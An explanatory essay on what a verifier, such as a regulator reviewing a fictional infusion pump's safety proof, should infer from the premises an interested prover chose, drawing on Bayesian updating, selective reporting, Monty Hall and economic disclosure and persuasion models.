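# What a verifier should infer from the assumptions an interested prover chose

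## A valid proof and the premises it rests on

A safety proof deduces from stated premises that a system will not cause a certain kind of harm. Engineers write such proofs about operating-system kernels, flight-control software and medical devices, and advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want developers to write them about AI systems. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises hold. The premises include every modelling assumption and definition the deduction depends on, whether or not it is labelled a premise.

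The prover presents the proof and gains if the verifier accepts it. The verifier checks the proof and decides whether to rely on its conclusion. The prover often chooses the premises too, and it tends to know more about the system than the verifier does, so the verifier may learn something from that choice beyond what the proof establishes.

### The infusion pump

Suppose a firm (the prover) has built an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's body at a programmed rate, and wants a regulator (the verifier) to approve it. The pump reads the flow from a sensor, and its software stops delivery before the measured dose gets too close to a limit. The firm proves the statement S, "the pump never exceeds the dose limit", from the premise A2, "sensor error is at most 1%". It could have tried to prove S from A1, "sensor error is at most 10%", and the regulator knows this.

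The firm is fictional, but its setting is real. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* attributed many of the underlying problems to deficiencies in design and engineering. Researchers have applied formal methods to these devices. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) uses a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations, to check that a family of pump models gives no dose immediately after an alarm. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) looks for safety risks in the design of a real syringe pump, the T34.

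### What a check of the proof settles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as valid if and only if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity concerns the link between A2 and S, which a program called a proof assistant can check. Lean is one such program, and its published instructions for validating a proof distinguish whether the theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Neither answer bears on whether the pump's sensor stays within 1%, which someone has to find out by testing the sensor on a bench.

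Published measurements give reason to do so. *Precision and reliability study of hospital infusion pumps*, a systematic review, reports that a droplet detector in the wrong position raises the error by up to 25%, which would break A1 as well as A2. Another review, *Flow rate accuracy of infusion devices within healthcare settings*, describes a laboratory test of elastomeric pumps, which use a stretched balloon to push the drug out. At a setting of 12 mL/h, one model delivered 17.3 mL/h on average. Another averaged 10.1 mL/h, just outside its manufacturer's stated range of 8.0 to 9.8. A stated tolerance is still an empirical claim after a firm has copied it into a formal proof.

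Lean's instructions set out a series of increasingly strict checks. Check marks in the editor mean that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every deduction, has accepted the proof relative to whatever axioms are in force. A command lists those axioms, and if any are custom additions to the three standard ones, the theorem holds only relative to them. For the strictest check, the verifier writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, and a separate tool tests whether the prover's theorem matches it. Even then, the verifier relies on the soundness of the logic, on the kernel, on the comparison tool and its sandbox, and on having written the right statement.

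*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how much the list of axioms can matter. The security company found an extreme input on which Lean's logical definition of a string operation gives an empty string, while the compiled code returns the whole original string. With an axiom that lets proofs rely on compiled code, this mismatch yields a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepted the proof. The company stressed that the kernel was not at fault. The deduction was valid but one of its premises was false, and a reader would find that premise only by asking Lean to list the axioms.

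Lean's instructions call proof attempts "malicious" if they go out of their way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs under the same heading. An interested prover doesn't need to do any of this. The pump firm's proof can pass all of these checks because the firm used its discretion earlier, when it chose 1%.

### Stronger and weaker premises

A premise A is stronger than a premise B if A implies B but B does not imply A. Every sensor that stays within 1% also stays within 10%, but not vice versa, so A2 is stronger than A1. The term can mislead, because a proof from a stronger premise gives a weaker guarantee. If the sensor's error drifts to 4%, a proof from A1 still applies to the pump, but a proof from A2 does not.

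Engineers who assemble systems from separately specified components use the same ordering. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines an assume-guarantee contract as two sets of behaviours, one the designer assumes and one the component guarantees. Any component behaviour in the assumed set must also be in the guaranteed set. For contracts in a standard form, one contract refines a second if its assumed set contains the second's and its guaranteed set lies inside the second's. A component that meets the first contract then also meets the second. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes refinement as stricter guarantees under weaker assumptions, "for a larger class of compatible environments". This ordering ranks a proof of S from A1 above a proof of S from A2,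 regardless of what anyone believes about the sensor.

AI agents wrote a compression library and proved in Lean that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A premise of this theorem, the limit on input size, was later made less restrictive. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, quotes a version that applies to inputs of less than 1 gigabyte. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) gave a version that replaces the fixed bound with a limit that the caller sets. The earlier theorem does not cover an input of 3 gigabytes, but the later one does if the caller sets the limit high enough.

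The strongest premise is one that nothing can satisfy. It implies every statement, so a proof from it guarantees nothing. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) reports an example from a software architecture class. Six teams of students specified the control software of a simplified microwave oven and had to prove three safety requirements for the whole system from their requirements for its parts. All six teams produced their proofs, but only one had written requirements that anybody could implement. One of the other teams had required the remaining seconds to decrease whenever the oven is cooking, and to stay constant whenever the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a digit. These requirements conflict when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody presses a digit.

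The same researchers found faulty component requirements in two of their own large-scale analyses, and they remark that engineers trying to produce a proof can change requirements until no component could meet them. Nobody in that classroom had a product to sell, so the wish to finish a proof may be enough to distort a premise. A prover with a commercial interest has a further reason to do so.

### Premises in definitions and in the limits of a model

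The premise "sensor error is at most 1%" is explicit. Other premises are harder to find, and some are implicit in the wording of S. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* include "key bounce", in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so the user programs 10 mL/hour and the pump registers 100. Suppose the firm has defined the dose limit in terms of the registered rate. A pump that delivers 100 mL/hour then satisfies S while the patient receives ten times the intended rate. The proof is valid, but it relies on the unstated premise that the registered rate is the rate the user meant to enter.

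The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, though it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. A user can even override the standard definitions of the natural numbers. Its remedy is for an expert to read the statement and confirm that it matches the claim. According to the software newsletter Computer Things, bugs in the theorem prover are far rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong. If that is right, a verifier with limited time should spend more of it on the statement and its premises than on the theorem prover.

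A proof also depends on what its model leaves out. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) examines a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which lets patients partly control their own dose of pain medicine. The safety property is that the pump administers nothing after a power failure. The modelled nurse plugs the pump in, programs it, gives the treatment, and then turns it off and unplugs it. The pump is safe under this workflow because nobody unplugs it during treatment, but the property fails once the model allows an unexpected unplugging. The workflow already contained the assumption that the pump stays plugged in during treatment, so no one had to state it.

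The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, have tried to disclose such premises. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, hardware that works correctly and that nobody has tampered with, and about 1,200 lines of boot code. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, which the developers say outright they know to be untrue. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing channels. The developers also argue that an exhaustive list helps because people then have to trust only a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is a fair argument for disclosure, but a list of assumptions doesn't show why a prover chose to prove some things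 and assume others.

The compression library shows how much the boundary matters. The blogger behind kirancodes had an AI agent fuzz the code, feeding it malformed inputs in over 105 million runs. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code. It did find a crash in the archive parser, which the library's developers had proved nothing about, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. Both bugs were outside the boundary, and the proofs appear to have worked as intended inside it.

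### From the premise to the probability of safety

The verifier has to turn all this into a degree of confidence in S. Let P(A) be the verifier's probability that the premise holds. Whatever A and S are, the rules of probability split P(S) into the case where A holds and the case where it fails:

P(S) = P(A) × P(S|A) + P(not-A) × P(S|not-A)

Here P(S|A) is the probability of S given A. A valid proof makes it equal to 1, since S cannot fail while A holds. The last term cannot be negative, so

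P(S) ≥ P(A).

If a proof is valid, the verifier should be at least as confident in its conclusion as in its premise. If the regulator gives A2 a probability of 0.90 and A1 a probability of 0.99, then P(S) is at least 0.90 given a proof from A2, and at least 0.99 given a proof from A1. P(S) may be higher, because a pump with a poor sensor might still respect the limit. If the regulator thinks this happens half the time when A2 fails, P(S) is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

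Real proofs have many premises, and doubts about them add up. A statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. The uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Suppes. Twenty premises that are each 99% probable therefore guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 80% probable. The verifier can leave out of the sum any premise that the conclusion does not need. Below, A stands for all the needed premises together. In the pump's case, the only doubtful one is the sensor premise.

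*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same identity to risk reports. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A safety proof corresponds to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Machine checking removes most of the doubt about the calculations, but does not reduce doubt about the theory or the model.

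### The choice as evidence

Ord and his co-authors set deliberate fraud aside, and their formula contains no term for the motives of whoever selected the argument. The pump firm did select. It has private information, such as its own bench tests of the sensor and any failed attempts to prove S from A1, and this information may have shaped what it presented. Write c for the choice as the regulator sees it: the firm offered a proof from A2, and A1 is an unchosen alternative. Since the proof is valid whoever picked the premise, S still follows from A, and the identity becomes

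P(S|c) = P(A|c) + P(not-A|c) × P(S|not-A, c).

The prover's choice of premise can change both the probability that the premise holds and the probability that the pump is safe even if the premise fails, a case the proof does not cover.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the first change. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the odds of A (its probability divided by the probability of not-A) change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

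odds of A after c = odds of A before c × P(c|A) / P(c|not-A)

The regulator's probability of 0.90 for A2 is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose firms with accurate sensors also tend to write software with wide margins, so most of them can offer A1 and only 40% present A2, while 80% of firms with worse sensors present A2. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the probability of A2 to about 0.82. If the choice also lowers the chance of safety when A2 is false from 0.5 to 0.2, because a firm with a tolerant pump would probably have used A1, then P(S|c) is about 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.2, or roughly 0.85. That is below the floor of 0.90 that the regulator had before considering the choice, because the floor is now P(A|c), about 0.82.

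These figures are made up, and they determine whether a firm's choice of A2 raises or lowers the probability that A2 is true. If firms with poor sensors avoid A2 because they expect an inspector to measure the sensor, the two likelihoods might be swapped. The ratio would then be 2, and the probability of A2 would rise to about 0.95. If both kinds of firm present A2 equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability does not change.

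The firm's choice of premises raises four questions. Does the choice matter at all, given that S follows from A2 no matter who proposed it? Does a strong premise show that the firm is confident in the sensor, or that it tried to prove S from a weaker premise and failed? What should the regulator infer from an omission, such as a model that leaves out tampering with the pump, given the economic result called unraveling, in which the audience takes silence to mean the worst case? And if the firm tried thirty premises before finding one that yielded a proof, how much less weight should the regulator give that proof?

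## Whether it matters who chose the premises

Few verifiers can find out everything that bears on a premise, so it can matter to them who chose it and why. If a regulator asks the pump firm why it assumed a sensor error of at most 1%, the firm can reply that the proof is valid and the sensor either stays within 1% or doesn't, so the regulator need only check the proof and test the sensor. That reply works only if the regulator can learn everything relevant to the sensor's error.

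### The case for looking only at content

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, part of a logic textbook, someone hears that a senator got an idea from a dream and concludes that there must be something wrong with her reasons. A regulator that rejected the pump proof because a pump manufacturer wrote it would make the same mistake. The argument for ignoring the firm's choice goes further than this:

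1. The proof shows that S follows from A2, and a proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof.
2. Whether A2 is true depends on the sensor. The firm's reasons for writing A2 down do not change the sensor.
3. The regulator can assess A2 by examining the evidence about the sensor.
4. Once it has done so, the firm's choice of A2 adds no information.
5. The regulator should therefore be exactly as confident in S as if a stranger had offered the same proof.

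The claim that the choice adds no information has a precise form. One fact "screens off" another if, for someone who knows the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability in question. Let E be the evidence about the sensor. If the firm's choice c depends on the sensor only through E, then

P(A2|E, c) = P(A2|E).

Suppose the firm runs a bench test that passes 90% of sensors within 1% and 30% of worse sensors. It offers a proof from A2 if its sensor passes and from A1 if it fails. A regulator that starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the sensor is within 1% and sees it pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.3, which gives 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. The regulator then learns nothing more about the sensor from the firm's choice of A2, because it already knows the test result that determined the choice.

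### Where the case fails

Suppose instead that the firm keeps the test result to itself. A regulator that knows how the firm decides can infer from its choice that the sensor passed, so the regulator's probability for A2 still rises to 0.96. The choice is informative here because the regulator doesn't have the result. The argument for ignoring the choice holds only if E includes everything about the sensor that influenced the firm and the regulator can interpret E as well as the firm can. An engineer who has worked with a sensor for ten years may see a problem in a test record that looks fine to an outsider.

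Even complete evidence about the sensor doesn't show what the pump does when the sensor is worse than 1%, and the firm's choice of premise may be evidence about that too. How much this matters depends on how much doubt remains about the premise. If the regulator has tested the sensor thoroughly and gives A2 a probability of 0.999, P(S) is at least 0.999 whatever the regulator infers about the software from the firm's choice. If A2 has a probability of 0.90, the choice could affect P(S) a hundred times as much. A verifier can safely ignore who chose a premise if it can check that premise almost completely.

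Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), psychologists who study argument, take a similar position in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They accept that in some contexts an argument should "stand on its own", but they think medical advice from a doctor should be treated differently from medical advice on an anonymous blog. They explain that classical logic ignores sources because it deals only with statements that are clearly true or false. In their model, a report depends on whether the hypothesis is true and whether the source is reliable, and a single likelihood ratio accounts for both.

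Suppose a reliable firm states "the sensor stays within 1%" in 90% of cases where this is true and 10% of cases where it is false, while an unreliable firm states it 90% of the time whether or not it is true. The statement's likelihood ratio is 9 if it comes from the reliable firm and 1 if it comes from the unreliable one. If the regulator thinks the firm is equally likely to be either kind, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Hahn and colleagues found in experiments that people's judgements of arguments also combined content and source multiplicatively, as the model predicts. The pump proof requires less trust than ordinary testimony because the regulator can check the deduction for itself and relies on the firm only for the premises.

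None of this commits the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a reference chapter, describes the error as drawing a conclusion solely from a claim's origin, and says that the origin may still be informative. The firm's wish for approval is very weak evidence by itself. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, because firms want approval whether their sensors are good or bad. LibreTexts also gives a hypothetical example in which Freud dismisses a patient's reasons for believing in God because she needed a strong father figure, but she might have needed one whether or not God exists.

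A regulator can learn from a firm's choice of premise, because firms with different sensors or software may choose differently. The firm's motives matter only because they help the regulator predict how those choices would differ. The inference can also favour the firm. If it assumes a sensor error of 1%, the best explanation may be that it measured the error and found it to be that small.

### How a premise differs from a selected fact

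The best-known treatments of one-sided argument concern people who select true facts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines an arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but may leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the buyer takes each fact at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

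Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with both biases equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads. If he reports all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. If he had decided to report those three flips only when all ten together made a bias towards heads more than 98% probable, at least eight flips were heads and the odds are at least 64 to 1 that the coin favours heads. The same true report therefore supports different conclusions depending on how he chose what to report.

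When the firm writes "sensor error is at most 1%" at the head of its proof, it asks the regulator to grant that premise for the sake of the deduction. The regulator therefore cannot accept the premise as a fact and then worry only about which other facts the firm left out. Stating a premise is not evidence that it is true. If it were, the firm could make its pump look safer simply by assuming more.

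A submission to the regulator will usually also contain selected facts. One is the theorem "if A2, then S", which is true if the proof is valid, though the firm may have picked it from several theorems it could prove. The firm may also offer facts to support the premise. If it reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth sensors in a batch of ten stayed within 1%, the regulator faces the coin problem again. The report supports the premise if the firm named those three sensors in advance, but counts against it if the firm listed every sensor that passed, because the other seven then failed. For the premise itself, the regulator has to ask both whether it is true and why the firm selected it.

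Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. He argues that someone who already knows a subject well has no reason to think a one-sided argument leaves out facts they don't know. A regulator that has tested the same model of sensor in a dozen other pumps is in much the same position regarding the sensor.

### Monty Hall and coarsening at random

The coin shows that the same true report can support opposite conclusions. The Monty Hall problem, named after a game-show host, makes it possible to say exactly when a report can be taken at face value. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one of them hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers a switch to door 3. Yudkowsky points out that the right response depends on the host's rule:

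- If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch.
- If he always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize.
- If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, the contestant should stay.

Under the first rule, the host has to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3. If the prize is behind door 1, he can open either door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 2 with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is one third if he chooses at random, and it never exceeds one half, so switching never hurts.

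Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* attributes the usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem to conditioning in the wrong space. The "naive" space contains only the possible locations of the prize. The "sophisticated" space pairs each location with what the host might do there, and conditioning in that space gives the right answer. The paper also discusses three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* knows this and asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. Suppose *a* also knows that the jailer would never name *c* if he could avoid it. If the jailer names *c*, he could not have named *b*, so *a* can infer that *b* will live and that *a* will die. Knowing only that *c* will be executed would not let him infer this.

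Working in the sophisticated space also requires probabilities for what the host or the jailer would have said in each situation. The naive space is good enough when a condition that statisticians call "coarsening at random" holds. A message satisfies this condition if the probability of receiving it is the same in every state of the world that it allows. Receiving the message then gives no information beyond the fact that it is true.

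The condition often fails. With q = 1, the host always opens door 2 if the prize is behind door 1 or door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open can rule it out and leave the relative odds of the other two doors unchanged. But the host opens door 3 only if the prize is behind door 2, so a contestant who sees door 3 open knows where the prize is. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every choice of probabilities only if the possible messages never overlap.

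van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, give an example with a fair die. A speaker who has seen the roll must report either that it is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 or that it is among 3, 4, 5 and 6. If both reports are true, he picks one at random. A listener who hears the first report might give each of its four numbers a probability of 1/4. In 6,000 rolls, though, the speaker makes that report about 3,000 times, and the roll is a 3 in only about 500 of them. The correct probability of a 3 is 1/6, because half of the 3s end up under the other report.

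Whenever a stronger premise is true, so is the weaker one. For example, every sensor within 1% is also within 10%. Suppose for now that firms can only make true statements about their sensors. The regulator estimates that 90% of sensors stay within 1%, another 9% stay within 10%, and firms with the remaining 1% say nothing. Of the firms whose sensors stay within 1%, 80% state "within 1%" and the rest state "within 10%". If the regulator takes "within 10%" at face value, it will put the probability that the sensor is also within 1% at 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The correct probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.09), or about 0.67, because most firms that could have made the stronger statement did so.

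### What changes when the message may be false

Grünwald and Halpern assume that observations are accurate, meaning that a message never rules out the true state. A firm's premise may be false. If the regulator conditioned on A2 as though it were an accurate message, it would assign A2 a probability of 1 and so assume what it needs to examine.

The theorem does meet the assumption. A valid proof of "if A2, then S" rules out a pump that exceeds the dose limit even though its sensor is within 1%. Three states remain. The condition for taking the proof at face value is that the firm is equally likely to offer it in all three, including the two in which A2 is false. The table starts from the regulator's earlier estimates that A2 has a probability of 0.90 and that the pump has a 0.50 probability of staying within the limit if A2 is false. The last two columns give invented probabilities that the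 firm offers a proof from A2.

| State | Probability before considering the choice | Chance of offering A2, first case | Chance of offering A2, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor within 1%, limit respected | 0.90 | 60% | 60% |
| Sensor worse than 1%, limit respected | 0.05 | 60% | 30% |
| Sensor worse than 1%, limit exceeded | 0.05 | 60% | 90% |

In the first case the choice changes nothing, and P(S) stays at 0.95. In the second, firms whose sensors are worse than 1% offer A2 in 60% of cases on average, the same rate as firms with good sensors, so the probability of A2 stays at 0.90. But among firms with worse sensors, those with unsafe pumps offer A2 more often, so the choice of A2 lowers the chance that a pump with a worse sensor respects the limit from 0.5 to 0.25. P(S) falls to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.925. A regulator that asked only whether the choice was evidence about the sensor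 would miss this fall in P(S).

Verifiers rarely know these percentages. When the selection rule is unknown, Van Ommen and his co-authors treat the update as a game against a speaker who tries to make prediction as hard as possible. For the die, under a standard way of scoring predictions, the safest answer to the first report is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. They concede that real speakers seldom try to be uninformative, and that a company is more likely to want "to present its performance in the best light". A regulator would therefore be wrong to assume that the pump firm behaves like the speaker in this game. The game also assumes that messages are true.

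de Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with Incomplete Observations*, represent complete ignorance of the selection rule with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Their updating rule generally gives the lower end of such a range, and it can leave a decision partly undetermined. For the pump, complete ignorance would be crippling, since a likelihood ratio that could be anything allows any probability for A2. If the regulator can at least confine the ratio to between one half and 2, the probability lies between about 0.82 and 0.95. It needs some knowledge of how firms choose, even if that knowledge is rough.

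### When the choice reveals nothing

*Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* credits Shafer with the general point that someone who learns a proposition also learns that they were told this one, out of many they might have been told. The choice of premise is uninformative if this second piece of information is worthless, which can happen in at least four ways.

Someone other than the prover may have chosen the premises. If a published standard requires every manufacturer to assume a sensor error of at most 1%, a verifier can infer nothing about the firm's pump from its use of A2. The verifier might still learn something from the firm's decision to apply for approval, and from any premise that the standard lets the firm choose.

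There may have been no feasible alternative to A2. Suppose the treatment requires the pump to deliver up to 95% of the dose limit reliably. A sensor that reads 10% low would show 95% when the true dose was nearly 106% of the limit, so software that allowed a reading of 95% could exceed the limit. Software that stopped early enough to be safe would cut some treatments short. Nobody could then prove S from A1 for a pump that did its job, so a verifier could infer nothing about this particular firm from its choice of A2. This holds only if the obstacle is common to all such pumps. If S could not be proved from A1 only because this firm's software was badly written, the verifier can infer something about the pump from the lack of an alternative.

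The firm may also have known no more about the sensor than the regulator. Perhaps it bought the sensor, read the same data sheet as the regulator, ran no tests, and copied the 1% figure into its proof. Its choice then cannot reflect anything hidden about the sensor. Even then, the firm probably knows more than the regulator about the software, which it wrote, and about its attempts at a proof, which the regulator didn't see.

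Finally, every firm might have made the same choice whatever it knew, which economists call pooling. If all pump makers start from a template that assumes 1%, those with excellent sensors and those with poor ones will both submit proofs from A2. The choice is uninformative only if both kinds of firm make it. A firm that departed from the template and offered A1 could still reveal something. This custom of using the template may not last if firms learn that the regulator draws conclusions from their premises, since they would then have a reason to choose with those conclusions in mind.

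## What economic models of persuasion say about the choice

When a firm anticipates what the regulator will infer from its premises, economists model the two as players in a game. The firm is the sender, who wants to influence a decision, and the regulator is the receiver, who makes it. The sender's private information is called its type. In an equilibrium, each type makes the choice that serves it best given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver applies Bayes' rule to the choices that the types actually make. The model therefore determines the likelihoods that the regulator had to guess in the earlier examples. They vary widely between models, depending mostly on what the sender knows when it chooses and on whether the receiver can verify what the sender presents.

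### Unraveling

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) uses the term "persuasion games" for games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published such a model in 1981. In both, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) put it in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. The unraveling argument shows why senders with bad news still can't do reasonably well by keeping quiet.

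In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each student can show an employer a transcript or say nothing, and the employer values a silent student at the average of all silent students.

1. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their transcripts. The silent students then average 2.9.
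2. A student with 3.5 would be valued at 2.9 for staying silent, so she shows her transcript. So does everyone else above 2.9.
3. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so everyone between 2.45 and 2.9 now prefers to disclose.
4. The average of the silent students falls again, to about 2.23, and the process continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to disclose.

The process cannot stop earlier. Suppose the employer values a silent student at some grade T above 2.0. Every student above T discloses, so the silent students are all at or below T and average less than T, which means the employer's valuation was too high. In equilibrium, the employer assumes a silent student has the lowest grade, 2.0, and every student above 2.0 discloses.

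The argument assumes that every student has a transcript, that the employer knows this, and that showing it is free. It also assumes that a student always gains from a higher estimate. But an employer that hires anyone with an expected average of at least 2.9 would hire the whole class without seeing any transcripts, because the class averages 3.0, so no student would need to disclose anything. A regulator that only approves or rejects may be in a similar position.

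If disclosure has a cost c, the student who is just willing to disclose has a grade T that satisfies

T − c = average grade of students below T.

With evenly spread grades, this gives T = 2 + 2c. If showing a transcript is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 stays silent, and the employer values them at 2.3. A student with a 2.5 would gain only 0.2 by disclosing, which is less than the 0.3 lost. Smith credits this kind of model to Jovanovic and Verrecchia. The model matters for proofs because proving a theorem from a weaker premise can take months of extra work.

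### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect a firm's share price but not its future earnings. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing.

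Suppose a fraction p of the students have lost their transcripts. Let μ be the average grade of the whole class, F(T) the share of students below T, and m(T) the average grade of those students. If students with transcripts disclose only when they are above T, the employer's estimate for a silent student is

[pμ + (1 − p) F(T) m(T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)].

In equilibrium, the silent students' average equals T, since a student exactly at T must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If one student in five has lost the transcript, T is about 2.62. Out of 100 students, the 20 who lost their transcripts average 3.0, and about 25 others hide theirs and average about 2.31. Together, these silent students average about 2.62. If half the students have lost their transcripts, T rises to about 2.83.

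Silence still lowers the receiver's estimate here, because T is always below the class average, but no longer to the lowest possible value. Smith also reports Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's result that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that silence could justify under any disclosure policy. An employer that knows one transcript in five is missing, but doesn't know which students choose to disclose, can be sure that the silent students average at least 2.62, so it would be wrong to read every silence as a 2.0.

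Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug development, where outsiders do not know when a firm receives its trial results. If a firm clearly has the information, as when it redacts a contract it must file, he thinks disclosure costs are a more likely explanation for its silence. Managers disclose bad news more often than either model predicts, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Both models assume that managers care only about the current share price. A pump firm that expects to bring its next five products to the same regulator might also disclose more than the models predict.

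### Choosing an investigation

In the disclosure models, the sender's evidence already exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow instead let the sender decide what evidence to produce. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

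Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she would convict only the 30. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 30 of the 70. The probability of guilt after such a report is 30/60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

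Bayes' rule allows this because it restricts only the average of the judge's possible conclusions, which must equal her initial probability:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. When she convicts, guilt is only as likely as innocence, which is just enough for her to convict. The investigation doesn't make her right more often. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone, and following the reports also makes her right in 70, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

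The judge learns nothing about the defendant from the prosecutor's choice of investigation. The prosecutor knows no more than the judge when he chooses, so he would choose the same investigation whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, and the likelihood ratio of the choice is 1. The judge still needs to know the design to interpret the report. A report of "guilty" from a perfect investigation would prove guilt, but under this design it has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7), or 7/3, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into even odds.

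The analysis so far assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide an unfavourable result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the possible outcomes are the same even if he sees the result in private and may withhold some or all of it, as long as whatever he reports is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She can then read a missing report as "innocent", much as the employer reads a missing transcript. They consider the model a reasonable approximation for drug trials, because firms have to register the design before they enrol any patients.

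### A sender with private information

A drug firm may already have private data when it registers a trial. Koessler and Skreta (2021) give the example of a firm that knows of some side effects and chooses a trial design that avoids them. Consumers who understand this could infer from the design that the side effects exist.

How strongly a narrow trial suggests a side effect depends on what other firms do. Suppose 20% of drugs have a certain side effect and the firms that make them know it. If 70% of those firms choose a trial too narrow to detect it, and 10% of the other firms choose the same trial for unrelated reasons, the probability of the side effect given a narrow trial is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or about 0.64. If all firms ran narrow trials to save money, the probability would stay at 0.20. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) makes the same point about product tests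 that are unlikely to uncover faults or that skip some features.

Hedlund (2014), in *Bayesian signaling*, gives conditions under which such inferences always succeed. A sender has imperfect private information about whether the state of the world is good or bad, and its type is either favourable or unfavourable depending on that information. It can choose any test of the state at no cost, but it can't prove what it privately knows. Its payoff rises continuously with the receiver's final belief that the state is good. Hedlund keeps only the equilibria that satisfy the intuitive criterion, a standard requirement that the receiver attribute an unexpected choice to one type if only that type could benefit from it.

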